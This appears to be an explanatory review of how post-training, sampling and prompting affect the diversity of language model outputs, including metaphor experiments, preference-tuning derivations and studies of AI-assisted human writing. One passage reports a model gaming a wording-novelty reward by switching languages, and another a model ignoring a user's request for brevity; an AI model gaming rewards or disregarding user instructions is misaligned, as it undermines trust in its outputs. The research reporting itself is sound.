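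Sampling settings then remove part of what the model has learned. Fortier and colleagues measured this with a model fine-tuned to write metaphors on five topics. On average, the most common vehicle for a topic made up 30% of the answers at temperature 1 without truncation, 39% with top-p at 0.9 and 48% with top-p at 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.2 while keeping top-p at 0.9 lowered the share to 28%. Truncation clearly adds to the concentration, but it doesn't explain why the most common vehicle already made up 30% of the answers without it.

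Some assistants favour one option too strongly for a sampling setting such as temperature to undo. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts for which every option should be equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option, and for some prompts the raw scores of the options differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 to one at temperature 2. The paper traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

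### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy objective as pretraining, but on a far smaller collection of requests and good answers. It trains the model to reply in a set form. A base model may continue "Write a metaphor about time" with a second exercise, a forum comment or an advertisement for a writing course, whereas the tuned model writes a sentence beginning "Time is a …". Some of the variety lost at this stage is not useful.

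The objective also makes the model copy the range of the example answers. If a dataset has only one answer per request, or if one older model wrote all the answers, the tuned model has a narrow target to match. A broad dataset need not have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently reduce variety. Some models began with more variety than the target data and others with less, and fine-tuning could bring both groups closer to the target.

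### How preference tuning sharpens a distribution

The older method of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers human raters will prefer, and then train the assistant to score highly on it. DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Both methods start from this objective:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

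Here y is an answer to a given prompt, r(y) is its reward, π is the model in training, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)], measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

The best possible π follows from a rearrangement. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

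where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimum. Each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

Suppose two answers earn the same reward. Both are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays as it was in the reference model. Preference tuning with a fair reward would therefore leave equally good answers as varied as before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the reward is not fair because raters slightly prefer typical text. They write it as

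r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) The reference model's log probability stands in for typicality, because a model trained on a huge body of text gives high probability to conventional wording. With this reward, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

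Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 increases the large ones relative to the small ones. If the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and γ is 5, then 0.6⁵ = 0.078 and 0.4⁵ = 0.010, which rescale to about 88% and 12%. γ reaches 5 when α is only four times β, and developers often set β to 0.1 or less, so even a mild bias can have this effect.

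The effect on the tail is stronger. In the earlier example of words to follow "Time is a", suppose all five candidates are equally good and γ is 5. Then *river* rises from 0.50 to 0.967, *thief* falls from 0.25 to 0.030, and *train*, which started at 0.06, comes up about once in 41,000 draws. The effective number of answers drops from 3.6 to 1.2. For single words, this is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, except that the change is in the model's weights, so a user can't simply switch it off. Training a new model on the output and tuning it the same way would sharpen the distribution further.

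Under the same formula, a model can collapse without any typicality bias. Reward models may give slightly different scores to equally good answers. With β at 0.05, an accidental gap of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which turns an even split into 88 to 12. But the favoured answer would be arbitrary, so these errors explain why a model's output is narrow better than they explain why it so often favours the conventional choice.

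### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research as evidence of the bias. People tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To look for the same tendency in preference data, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

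The more typical answer was preferred more often than chance would predict. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being preferred. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness lowered α to between 0.46 and 0.49. A further test used five smaller base models to score 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and the model.

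These four datasets are weaker evidence than HelpSteer. Most of them lack separate correctness ratings, so the researchers did not match these pairs on correctness, and the preferred answers may have been more probable simply because they were better. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, so the dataset is little evidence of human taste. Equally correct answers in HelpSteer can still differ in quality, since a clearly written answer may be both more useful and more probable than a clumsy one.

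The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the derivation uses the log probability of a whole answer, while the HelpSteer regression uses the average per token. For a 200-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.003 on the total. With β at 0.05, this gives γ = 1.06, a very slight sharpening, whereas the same coefficient applied to a one-token answer would give γ = 12.4. The regression supports a positive α but doesn't show whether a real assistant has an exponent near 1 or near 5.

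Typicality is one of several biases in such data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, also lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting habits and flattery. These could make answers similar in form even when their ideas differ. If raters favour bulleted lists, for instance, a model may use them for both a travel plan and an apology.

### The case against post-training

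Two influential studies trace the loss of diversity to the preference-training stage. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, both trained to summarise Reddit posts. One had only instruction tuning, and the other also had RLHF. Each version generated 16 summaries per post for 500 posts, at temperature 1. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike, in both their word sequences and their embeddings. Its summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike, which suggests that RLHF leads the model to write in a similar style whatever the input.

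The result is narrower than its later reputation. A third measure, which checks whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instruction following, which is closer to what people use assistants for, though they suspected that their measures did not suit long answers. When they raised β, which by the derivation above should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, variety fell. This doesn't refute the derivation, because the formula describes the best possible model under the objective, which actual training may not reach. But it suggests that the formula is not a reliable guide to what happens in practice.

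Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether a model can stand in for a population of people with different minds. In one task, 150 simulated people each named, twice, the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". The researchers compared the variation between one person's two choices with the variation between different people's choices. If the two are equal, the population is homogeneous, meaning that everyone draws from the same distribution, however much individual answers vary. A higher temperature can make each simulated person less consistent without making any of them distinct. In another task, the simulated people judged which of two animals, or of two politicians, was more like a third, and the researchers estimated how many different concepts of each the population held.

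Murthy and colleagues compared ten 7-billion-parameter models in five pairs, each containing one model with preference tuning and one without. None of the models reached human levels of diversity, and those with preference tuning were generally less diverse than their counterparts. In four of the pairs, the counterpart had already been through instruction tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning well but hardly tests that of instruction tuning. The preferences in four of the pairs also came from AI systems rather than people, so human psychology can explain the result only indirectly.

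Slides for Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell's *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* cite Kirk's study for the claim that the loss of diversity "does not occur for SFT models". But that study used the instruction-tuned model as its starting point and did not compare it with the base model, so it can't show that instruction tuning preserves diversity.

Zhang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text, is not the whole cause. The researchers had successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1, continue poems, and scored variety as 100 × (1 − mean pairwise similarity). The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4, the instruction-tuned version 20.8 and the preference-tuned version 10.8. Each stage roughly halved the score, but the larger absolute loss came before training used any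 raters' preferences. Typicality bias can explain at most the second halving, unless a similar preference had shaped the answers used for instruction tuning.

### The case for the base model

Fortier and colleagues argue that the narrowness begins even earlier. They compared versions of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training, using the 100 open-ended questions from the Artificial Hivemind study. Across models, the mean similarity of answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.81 after instruction tuning and from 0.80 to 0.84 after preference tuning. Reinforcement learning barely changed it. Questions that produced more uniform answers after one stage also tended to do so after the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

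Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after instruction tuning. This seems right for the Olmo models, which had similarity scores of 0.79 and 0.81. The Tulu models scored 0.71 and 0.73, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers with *different* ideas. Much of Tulu's convergence on shared ideas may therefore have come with preference tuning, which raised its similarity by about 0.09. The comparison also leaves out the base models.

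To test whether instruction tuning creates favourites or only brings them out, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small, carefully chosen instruction dataset that contains no requests for metaphors, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used their likely vehicles. The researchers then sampled 100 metaphors per topic. Clear favourites appeared for four of the five topics, although the training metaphors had shown the model only the format.

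Next, they added one metaphor for each topic and trained again. In separate runs, the added metaphor used the most common vehicle from the first experiment, the second most common, the sixth most common, or an implausible one taken from food, as in "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon." One example with the most common vehicle raised that vehicle's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. With one example of its own, the sixth most common vehicle reached only 1% to 12%. The model didn't adopt the food vehicles at all, even though the test prompt matched the training prompt.

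Most of these runs adjusted only a small set of added weights. The researchers repeated the main conditions with full fine-tuning, and the table gives the share of answers that used each topic's dominant vehicle.

| Topic and dominant vehicle | Format only | One added example with that vehicle | One added food example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
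| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Instruction tuning can introduce a new convergence, though less easily than it strengthens an existing one. Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify one, but in their own follow-up the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after it was repeated five to seven times in the training data. The paper also underplays the last column of the table, where no answer used a food vehicle, yet the river's share dropped by 18 points and the photograph's by 47. A single odd example apparently weakened the model's preference for its favourite without replacing it, which is in tension with the suggestion that more diverse instruction data might not help.

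The researchers also looked for the favourites directly in base models. With the plain opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the vehicles varied widely, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, the base version of Llama 3.1 chose a river 87% of the time, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85% and 76% of the time. Other topics were less concentrated. For nostalgia, the top vehicle accounted for between 16% and 31% of completions.

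This is good evidence that a base model can produce assistant-like narrowness without post-training. It is harder to say whether the narrowness was "already there", because the result depends so much on the prompt. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors on other topics, 82% of Llama's completions compared time to a river. With three less conventional metaphors, only 27% did, and 71% used something other than a river or a thief. Post-training can also change which metaphor a model favours. The Olmo 3 base model mostly called time a thief, while the sample answers from all its post-trained versions call it a river. Some of a current base model's assistant-like behaviour may also come from the instruction data in its midtraining.

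The experiment covers five topics and one kind of task. All the fine-tuning used a single 8-billion-parameter model and about a thousand examples, whereas commercial developers may use millions. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text in depth. In a preliminary check, they found that how often a vehicle appears in that text does not by itself predict convergence, so the origin of the preferences remains unknown.

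### Following one base model through training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made a more direct comparison, which included the base model, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, using the same settings throughout. Their main measure of diversity was the average embedding distance between answers. The versions belong to three training routes: "Think" learns to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" answers directly, and "RL-Zero" goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

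| Route | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's variety. Nearly all of Think's loss came at instruction tuning, where its 2.3 million examples all came from two teacher models. Preference tuning then removed little more. Instruct lost less at instruction tuning and much more at preference tuning. Both ended with an average Vendi score of about 1.8 for 16 answers, down from 3.4. A study of only one of these models would attribute the loss to a different stage than a study of only the other, which may partly explain why the earlier literature disagrees.

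Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, and recommend using more than one or two teachers. This explanation is plausible but has not been cleanly tested. The Instruct route starts from the instruction-tuned Think model, not the base model, and continues with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, so its −38 is a partial recovery from −62. That recovery may come from the broader data or from further training of any kind.

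They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. With reasoning switched off, Think's accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on tasks with checkable answers, but variety did not return in any task category, so the loss is in the weights rather than the format of the reply.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, so optimising a reward doesn't always narrow a model much. The loss depended on the kind of reward. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, and versions rewarded for working code kept 88%. But RL-Zero also changed less in other respects. It solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think, and a judge preferred its stories to the base model's only half the time. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that when rewards make a model's answers less varied on problems it can solve, its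 answers also become less varied on unsolved problems, where variety would be most useful.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent drop after post-training occurs because the assistant leaves out irrelevant and unhelpful material and combines what several base-model answers would have said into one longer answer. Karouzos and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation by comparing only correct answers, and found that removing errors explained most of the drop on some tasks but clearly not on others. Less than 10% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 38% on another, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints.

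The trade-off between diversity and quality is starkest for stories, which have no correct answer. The Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 with the base model to about 2.6 with either assistant, while a language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time. If language models have the same bias toward typical text that Zhang and colleagues found in preference data, that percentage may overstate how much better the assistants' stories are.

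These results are compatible with what Fortier and colleagues found. A base model that receives a neutral opening draws on many kinds of text and gives varied answers. In an assistant-like context it draws on fewer kinds, and its preferred answers become more noticeable. Post-training puts the model in that context permanently, strengthens some of these preferences and sometimes replaces them. Pretraining seems to supply many of the preferences, and post-training seems to turn them into near-certainties. Nobody has run the metaphor experiment on the data and at the scale of a commercial assistant, so the relative size of the two contributions is still unknown.

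### Training objectives and model size

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, May 2026) also focuses on the role of context, but examines style instead of ideas. Mahapatra measured how often 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 existing models, and compared these frequencies with those in human-written text. On average, about 20 of the 24 features differed from the human frequency by more than 10%. Headings were about 170 times as common as in the human text, and semicolons were only 3% as common.

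Mahapatra first points to what he calls context shift. Training text includes novels, chat logs and manuals, but people mostly ask assistants to explain things, so the output reflects only the explanatory part of what the model learned. Some features then reinforce themselves. One heading makes a second likely, while a semicolon has little effect on the rest of the page. On this account, a model can predict perfectly and still sound monotonous. However, the comparison produces some of the effect, because human explanations also contain more headings than novels do, and the study doesn't compare the output with human answers to the same prompts.

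Model size made no clear difference: its correlation with stylistic deviation was 0.21, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only 13 models. Mahapatra also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, found no statistically significant difference (p > 0.25 for each), and concluded that alignment training does not make the problem worse. That conclusion is too firm, because the average deviation more than doubled in three of the four pairs, including a thirteenfold rise in one. A few extreme features dominate these averages, so a test on 24 features could easily miss a real change.

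The evidence that the training objective matters comes from four small models of 410 million parameters that Mahapatra trained from scratch. For three of them, the loss function included a bonus, weighted by λ, for spreading probability more evenly. With λ = 5, the distinct-4 score rose from 0.28 to 0.80, but perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing, rose from 48 to 787. A model that predicts this badly will rarely repeat itself, just as a random string of words rarely does. With λ = 0.1, distinct-4 rose to 0.41 while perplexity increased by only 11%, and the average frequency of the stylistic features came close to the human level. At that weight, the bonus increased variety with a tolerable loss of predictive accuracy, though only in a very small model and only in wording.

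## Can prompting, sampling or training restore variety?

A model that keeps giving the same answer may have lost the alternatives in training, or it may still be able to produce them but rarely do so. Attempts to restore variety help distinguish these cases. If a new prompt or sampling setting brings the variety back, the information was still in the model's weights. If only further training does, either the variety was gone or the prompts that researchers tried could not elicit it.

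### Sampling settings

Min-p sampling is a truncation rule that adapts to how certain the model is. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction m of the most probable token's:

keep token i if pᵢ ≥ m × max(p)

With the earlier probabilities for "Time is a" and m set to 0.1, the threshold is 0.05, a tenth of the probability of *river* (0.50). The rule therefore keeps *train* (0.06) and removes *sandwich* (0.04). If *river* had a probability of 0.95, the threshold would be 0.095 and the rule would remove every alternative. The rule is meant to let users raise the temperature without getting nonsense, but it adds little variety when one word is far more likely than the rest.

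Jiang and colleagues repeated their Artificial Hivemind test using min-p sampling, with m at 0.1 and the temperature at 2.0. They report that 81% of response pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.7, although fewer exceeded 0.9 than before. The 81% is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that 54% to 61% of pairs of answers with different ideas also exceed 0.7, depending on how they sorted the ideas. They also doubt that min-p is a fair test of sampling, because a reanalysis of human ratings that its developers collected found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

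Min-p and the higher temperature may still have helped a little. Jiang and colleagues describe their percentages as shares of response pairs, but the underlying heatmap appears to show average similarities for whole sets of answers, as their earlier top-p heatmap does. If so, the share of sets with an average similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%.

Other attempts to restore variety through sampling have also had weak results. Tripto and colleagues varied the settings of a single model that wrote YouTube comments, but the gains were small and statistically insignificant. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that answers stayed similar even at high temperatures. They attributed this partly to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. This fits Fortier and colleagues' finding that an assistant-like opening can make even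 a base model repetitive. Sampling settings only rescale the probabilities a prompt produces, whereas a new prompt can change them completely.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on their twelve metaphor topics and 15 models, with 50 answers per model to each prompt. They compared "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with five rewordings that they had fixed in advance:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
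- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity and originality
- an opening that casts the model as a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to consider what most language models would write, then do something different

On average, all five made both the individual models' answers and the pooled answers more varied. The poet prompt had the largest effect. It lowered the mean similarity of the pooled answers from about 0.66 to 0.56 and raised their effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary) from 44 to 120.

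Schaeffer and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the increased variety, because the poet prompt produced the shortest answers, about 26% shorter than the plain request. That argument is weak, since Liu and Shu found that shorter texts can get lower similarity scores from an encoder. The unexpected-domain prompt is better evidence because it increased variety while tripling the length of the answers.

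The poet prompt made each model's output more varied, but each model's average stayed close to the others'. When the researchers compared the average direction of each model's embeddings, the prompt increased the spread between models for only one of the twelve topics.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the gain was in ideas or only in wording by having Claude Fable 5 label the main idea in samples of 100 answers. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% with the plain request to 34% with the poet prompt. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. An idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers used it, and the share of answers without a counted idea roughly doubled, from 20% to around 40%. Those answers might contain many rare ideas or no clear idea, so the test can't show whether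 the poet prompt restored rare ideas. The researchers also did not measure quality.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to raters' taste for typical text, proposed a different kind of prompt. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, and works as follows:

1. An instruction tells the model to write five answers to the user's request and give each a probability. It can ask for answers from the whole distribution, or only for unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
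2. The model writes all five in one reply.
3. A program picks one at random or according to the stated probabilities, or keeps all five.
4. If more answers are needed, the program repeats the request. The researchers made six calls to get 30 answers.

The researchers' explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. If asked for a joke, it tells one well-known joke, but if asked for several jokes with their probabilities, it gives a range of jokes that could match the distribution the base model learned. The derivation shows only that such a match is possible. To check it, the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a large pretraining dataset, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12. Direct requests kept returning a few states, such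 as California and Texas.

Verbalized sampling raised the embedding diversity of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct prompting. When asked directly for a story that starts "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who had vanished from the bed she shared with Liam. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses during a set.

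The Tulu 3 models provide the clearest evidence that this variety survives post-training. In the poem test described earlier, the 70-billion-parameter model's score under direct prompting fell from 45.4 for the base model to 10.8 after preference tuning, less than a quarter of the original. Changing the prompt to verbalized sampling raised the preference-tuned model's score to about 30, or two thirds of the base model's. The remaining third may be lost, or another prompt might recover it.

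However, the five answers are not independent draws, because the first joke is already in the model's context when it writes the second, so it can avoid repeating itself. A plain request for five answers also allows this, which makes it the fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues included such a request in a study where people rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five answers with probabilities |
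|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities seems to matter for poems and stories, but for jokes a plain list brought nearly the whole gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for them on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all the answers reached 93% coverage, and a request that also asked for probabilities reached 87%. With a small Llama model, the plain request reached 92% and the one with probabilities reached 94%.

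The method uses more tokens and takes longer, which is wasteful for someone who wants a single joke. Both the basic method and plain lists also somewhat lowered quality, as scored by a language model judge, though less for larger models. Two more elaborate versions, in which the model reasons first or answers over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

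Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with human behaviour in one task, where models played people being asked to donate to charity. The method brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. With it, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the real conversations, but the simulated replies were still more complex than people's.

Users have to know about such prompts to benefit from them. Jiang and colleagues see this as a reason to work on training as well, while Schaeffer and colleagues point out that providers could add the instructions automatically. Even then, the variety of the final text depends largely on who chooses among the five answers. If users share raters' preference for typical text, they may often pick the most conventional answer when they choose for themselves.

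*CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights to encourage divergent thinking, and tests this on the ten-word Divergent Association Task. Before the change, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and the change lowered that share by 10.2 percentage points. Repetition within a model fell by only 2.4% on sentence-length answers and 5.5% on paragraph-length answers, so we evidently can't infer much about longer text from results on word lists.

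### Rewarding difference during training

Training can make variety the default. The simplest approach is the entropy bonus that Mahapatra added to the training loss of small models:

loss = cross-entropy − λH(q)

Here H(q) is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities. The bonus rewards spreading probability more evenly, whether or not the extra options are useful. For the five words that can follow "Time is a", entropy is highest when all five are equally likely, which makes *sandwich* as likely as *river*. A model can also raise its entropy by varying synonyms while repeating one idea.

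Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, instead reward differences in meaning. Their method, DARLING, has the model write eight answers to each prompt. A classifier trained on human judgements decides which answers mean the same thing. Each answer then earns

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning

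and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a model writes four jokes about programming. Two of them play on the double meaning of "bug", and each has a quality of 0.9. The other two are different from these and from each other, with qualities of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Joke | Quality | Share that differ | Reward | Relative to average, quality only | Relative to average, DARLING |
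|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke A | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Bug joke B | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.125 | −0.025 |
| Good, different joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.025 | +0.175 |
| Weak, different joke | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.275 | −0.125 |

Training on quality alone would mostly reinforce the bug joke. DARLING multiplies each joke's quality score by its novelty score, so novelty can't make up for poor quality. It therefore reinforces the good alternative and still discourages the weak joke.

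The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, which had already been post-trained. They compared it with a quality-only reward, a reward for unusual four-word sequences, and DivPO, a preference-tuning method. DivPO uses the most unusual of the good answers as the preferred example and the least unusual answer as the rejected one.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Answers distinct in meaning | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate for quality |
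|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Quality × unusual wording | 3.59 | 95.6% | 53.8% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

Training that rewarded only quality removed more than half of the distinct answers but barely changed the wording measure, so checking the wording alone would not have revealed the loss. The reward for unusual wording was also easy to exploit. On mathematics problems, the model often earned it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

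For the 8B model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety, since 5.49 is hardly above the starting value of 5.28. It did add variety to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which went from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26. When asked for one shop to try first for a leather wallet, that model had replied "Amazon" all four times. After training, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. It also explained each choice at length, although the user had asked it not to.

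These gains may be overstated. Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements that underlie the benchmark's measure of distinct answers, so DARLING optimised something very close to what the benchmark measures. Language models also judged the quality of the answers. The results on competition mathematics avoid both problems, because a program checks the answers. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% of problems with one attempt, compared with 23.4% after quality-only training. With 128 attempts per problem, the figures were 61.0% and 53.4%.

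*PRISM* (2026), which trains models to vary their answers on demand, argues that training also needs varied attempts, because reinforcement learning stalls once a model's attempts are all versions of one solution. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that work through the training examples. Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid answers, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. None of the results above includes human answers to the same prompts, so they can't show how close such training comes to human variety.

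### Mixing several models

A website or an application could also draw on several models. The multilingual figures from Davey and colleagues (a mean similarity of 0.857 within one model and 0.750 between models) give an idea of the possible gain. If K models contribute equally, two answers drawn at random come from the same model with probability 1/K, so

mean similarity = 0.750 + 0.107/K

This gives 0.804 for two models, 0.771 for five and 0.757 for fifteen. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, and no number of similar models would reach the human figure of 0.657. Tripto and colleagues saw the same pattern in their YouTube comments, where diversity rose sharply with the first few added models and then levelled off. Models from one provider were also more alike than models from different providers, so choosing unlike models helps more than adding many.

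Giving models different angles on a video did more to vary the topics and wording of their comments, while mixing models did more to vary tone, such as humour and sarcasm. In a small study of 30 videos, people rated sets of ten comments. Sets made with both methods scored nearly as high on diversity as human ones, but the human comments still seemed more natural and authentic. Variety also fell faster in the AI-generated sets than in the human ones as the number of comments grew, so a short thread may look convincingly varied even if a long one would not.

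## Does human writing become more alike when people use AI?

People who write with an AI assistant tend to produce texts that are slightly more alike than those of people who write alone. Controlled experiments consistently show this, although most used models that are now old. Studies of real writing communities before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are harder to interpret. Some find that style or code has converged, one finds that vocabulary has widened, and several of the trends began before the release.

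### Experiments on writing and brainstorming

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, to write short argumentative essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model) and one with InstructGPT, a version OpenAI tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The study collected 100 essays per condition.

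To compare the arguments, the researchers had a language model summarise each essay as a list of about seven key points, then measured how much the wording of the lists overlapped between essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8%, was significant. Each model had supplied roughly a third of the text in its essays, so the amount of help doesn't explain the difference. InstructGPT's five suggestions were more alike than GPT-3's, which fits the loss of variety in post-training.

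The platform recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own words from the model's. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied with an assistant as without one. The extra repetition across essays came from the text InstructGPT contributed. These results are for a single session, and the researchers caution that repeated use might have other effects.

An assistant can also influence writers through the ideas it suggests. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories for novelty and "usefulness", meaning suitability for the audience and prospects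 of publication.

| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The changes in similarity amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among the solo stories, which was only 8.1 points. The writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained most from the ideas, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while readers get a narrower set of stories. A follow-up, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), proposes giving the AI a range of personas as a remedy.

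Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found a similar pattern for brainstorming in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024). People who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas were more alike. The researchers attributed this to the model generating similar ideas for different people.

Convergence can also favour one group's style over another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) reported that AI suggestions shifted Indian writers towards Western styles. This reduces the differences between countries, and could do so even if Indian writers still differed from one another as much as before, so a study that measures variety within a single country would miss it.

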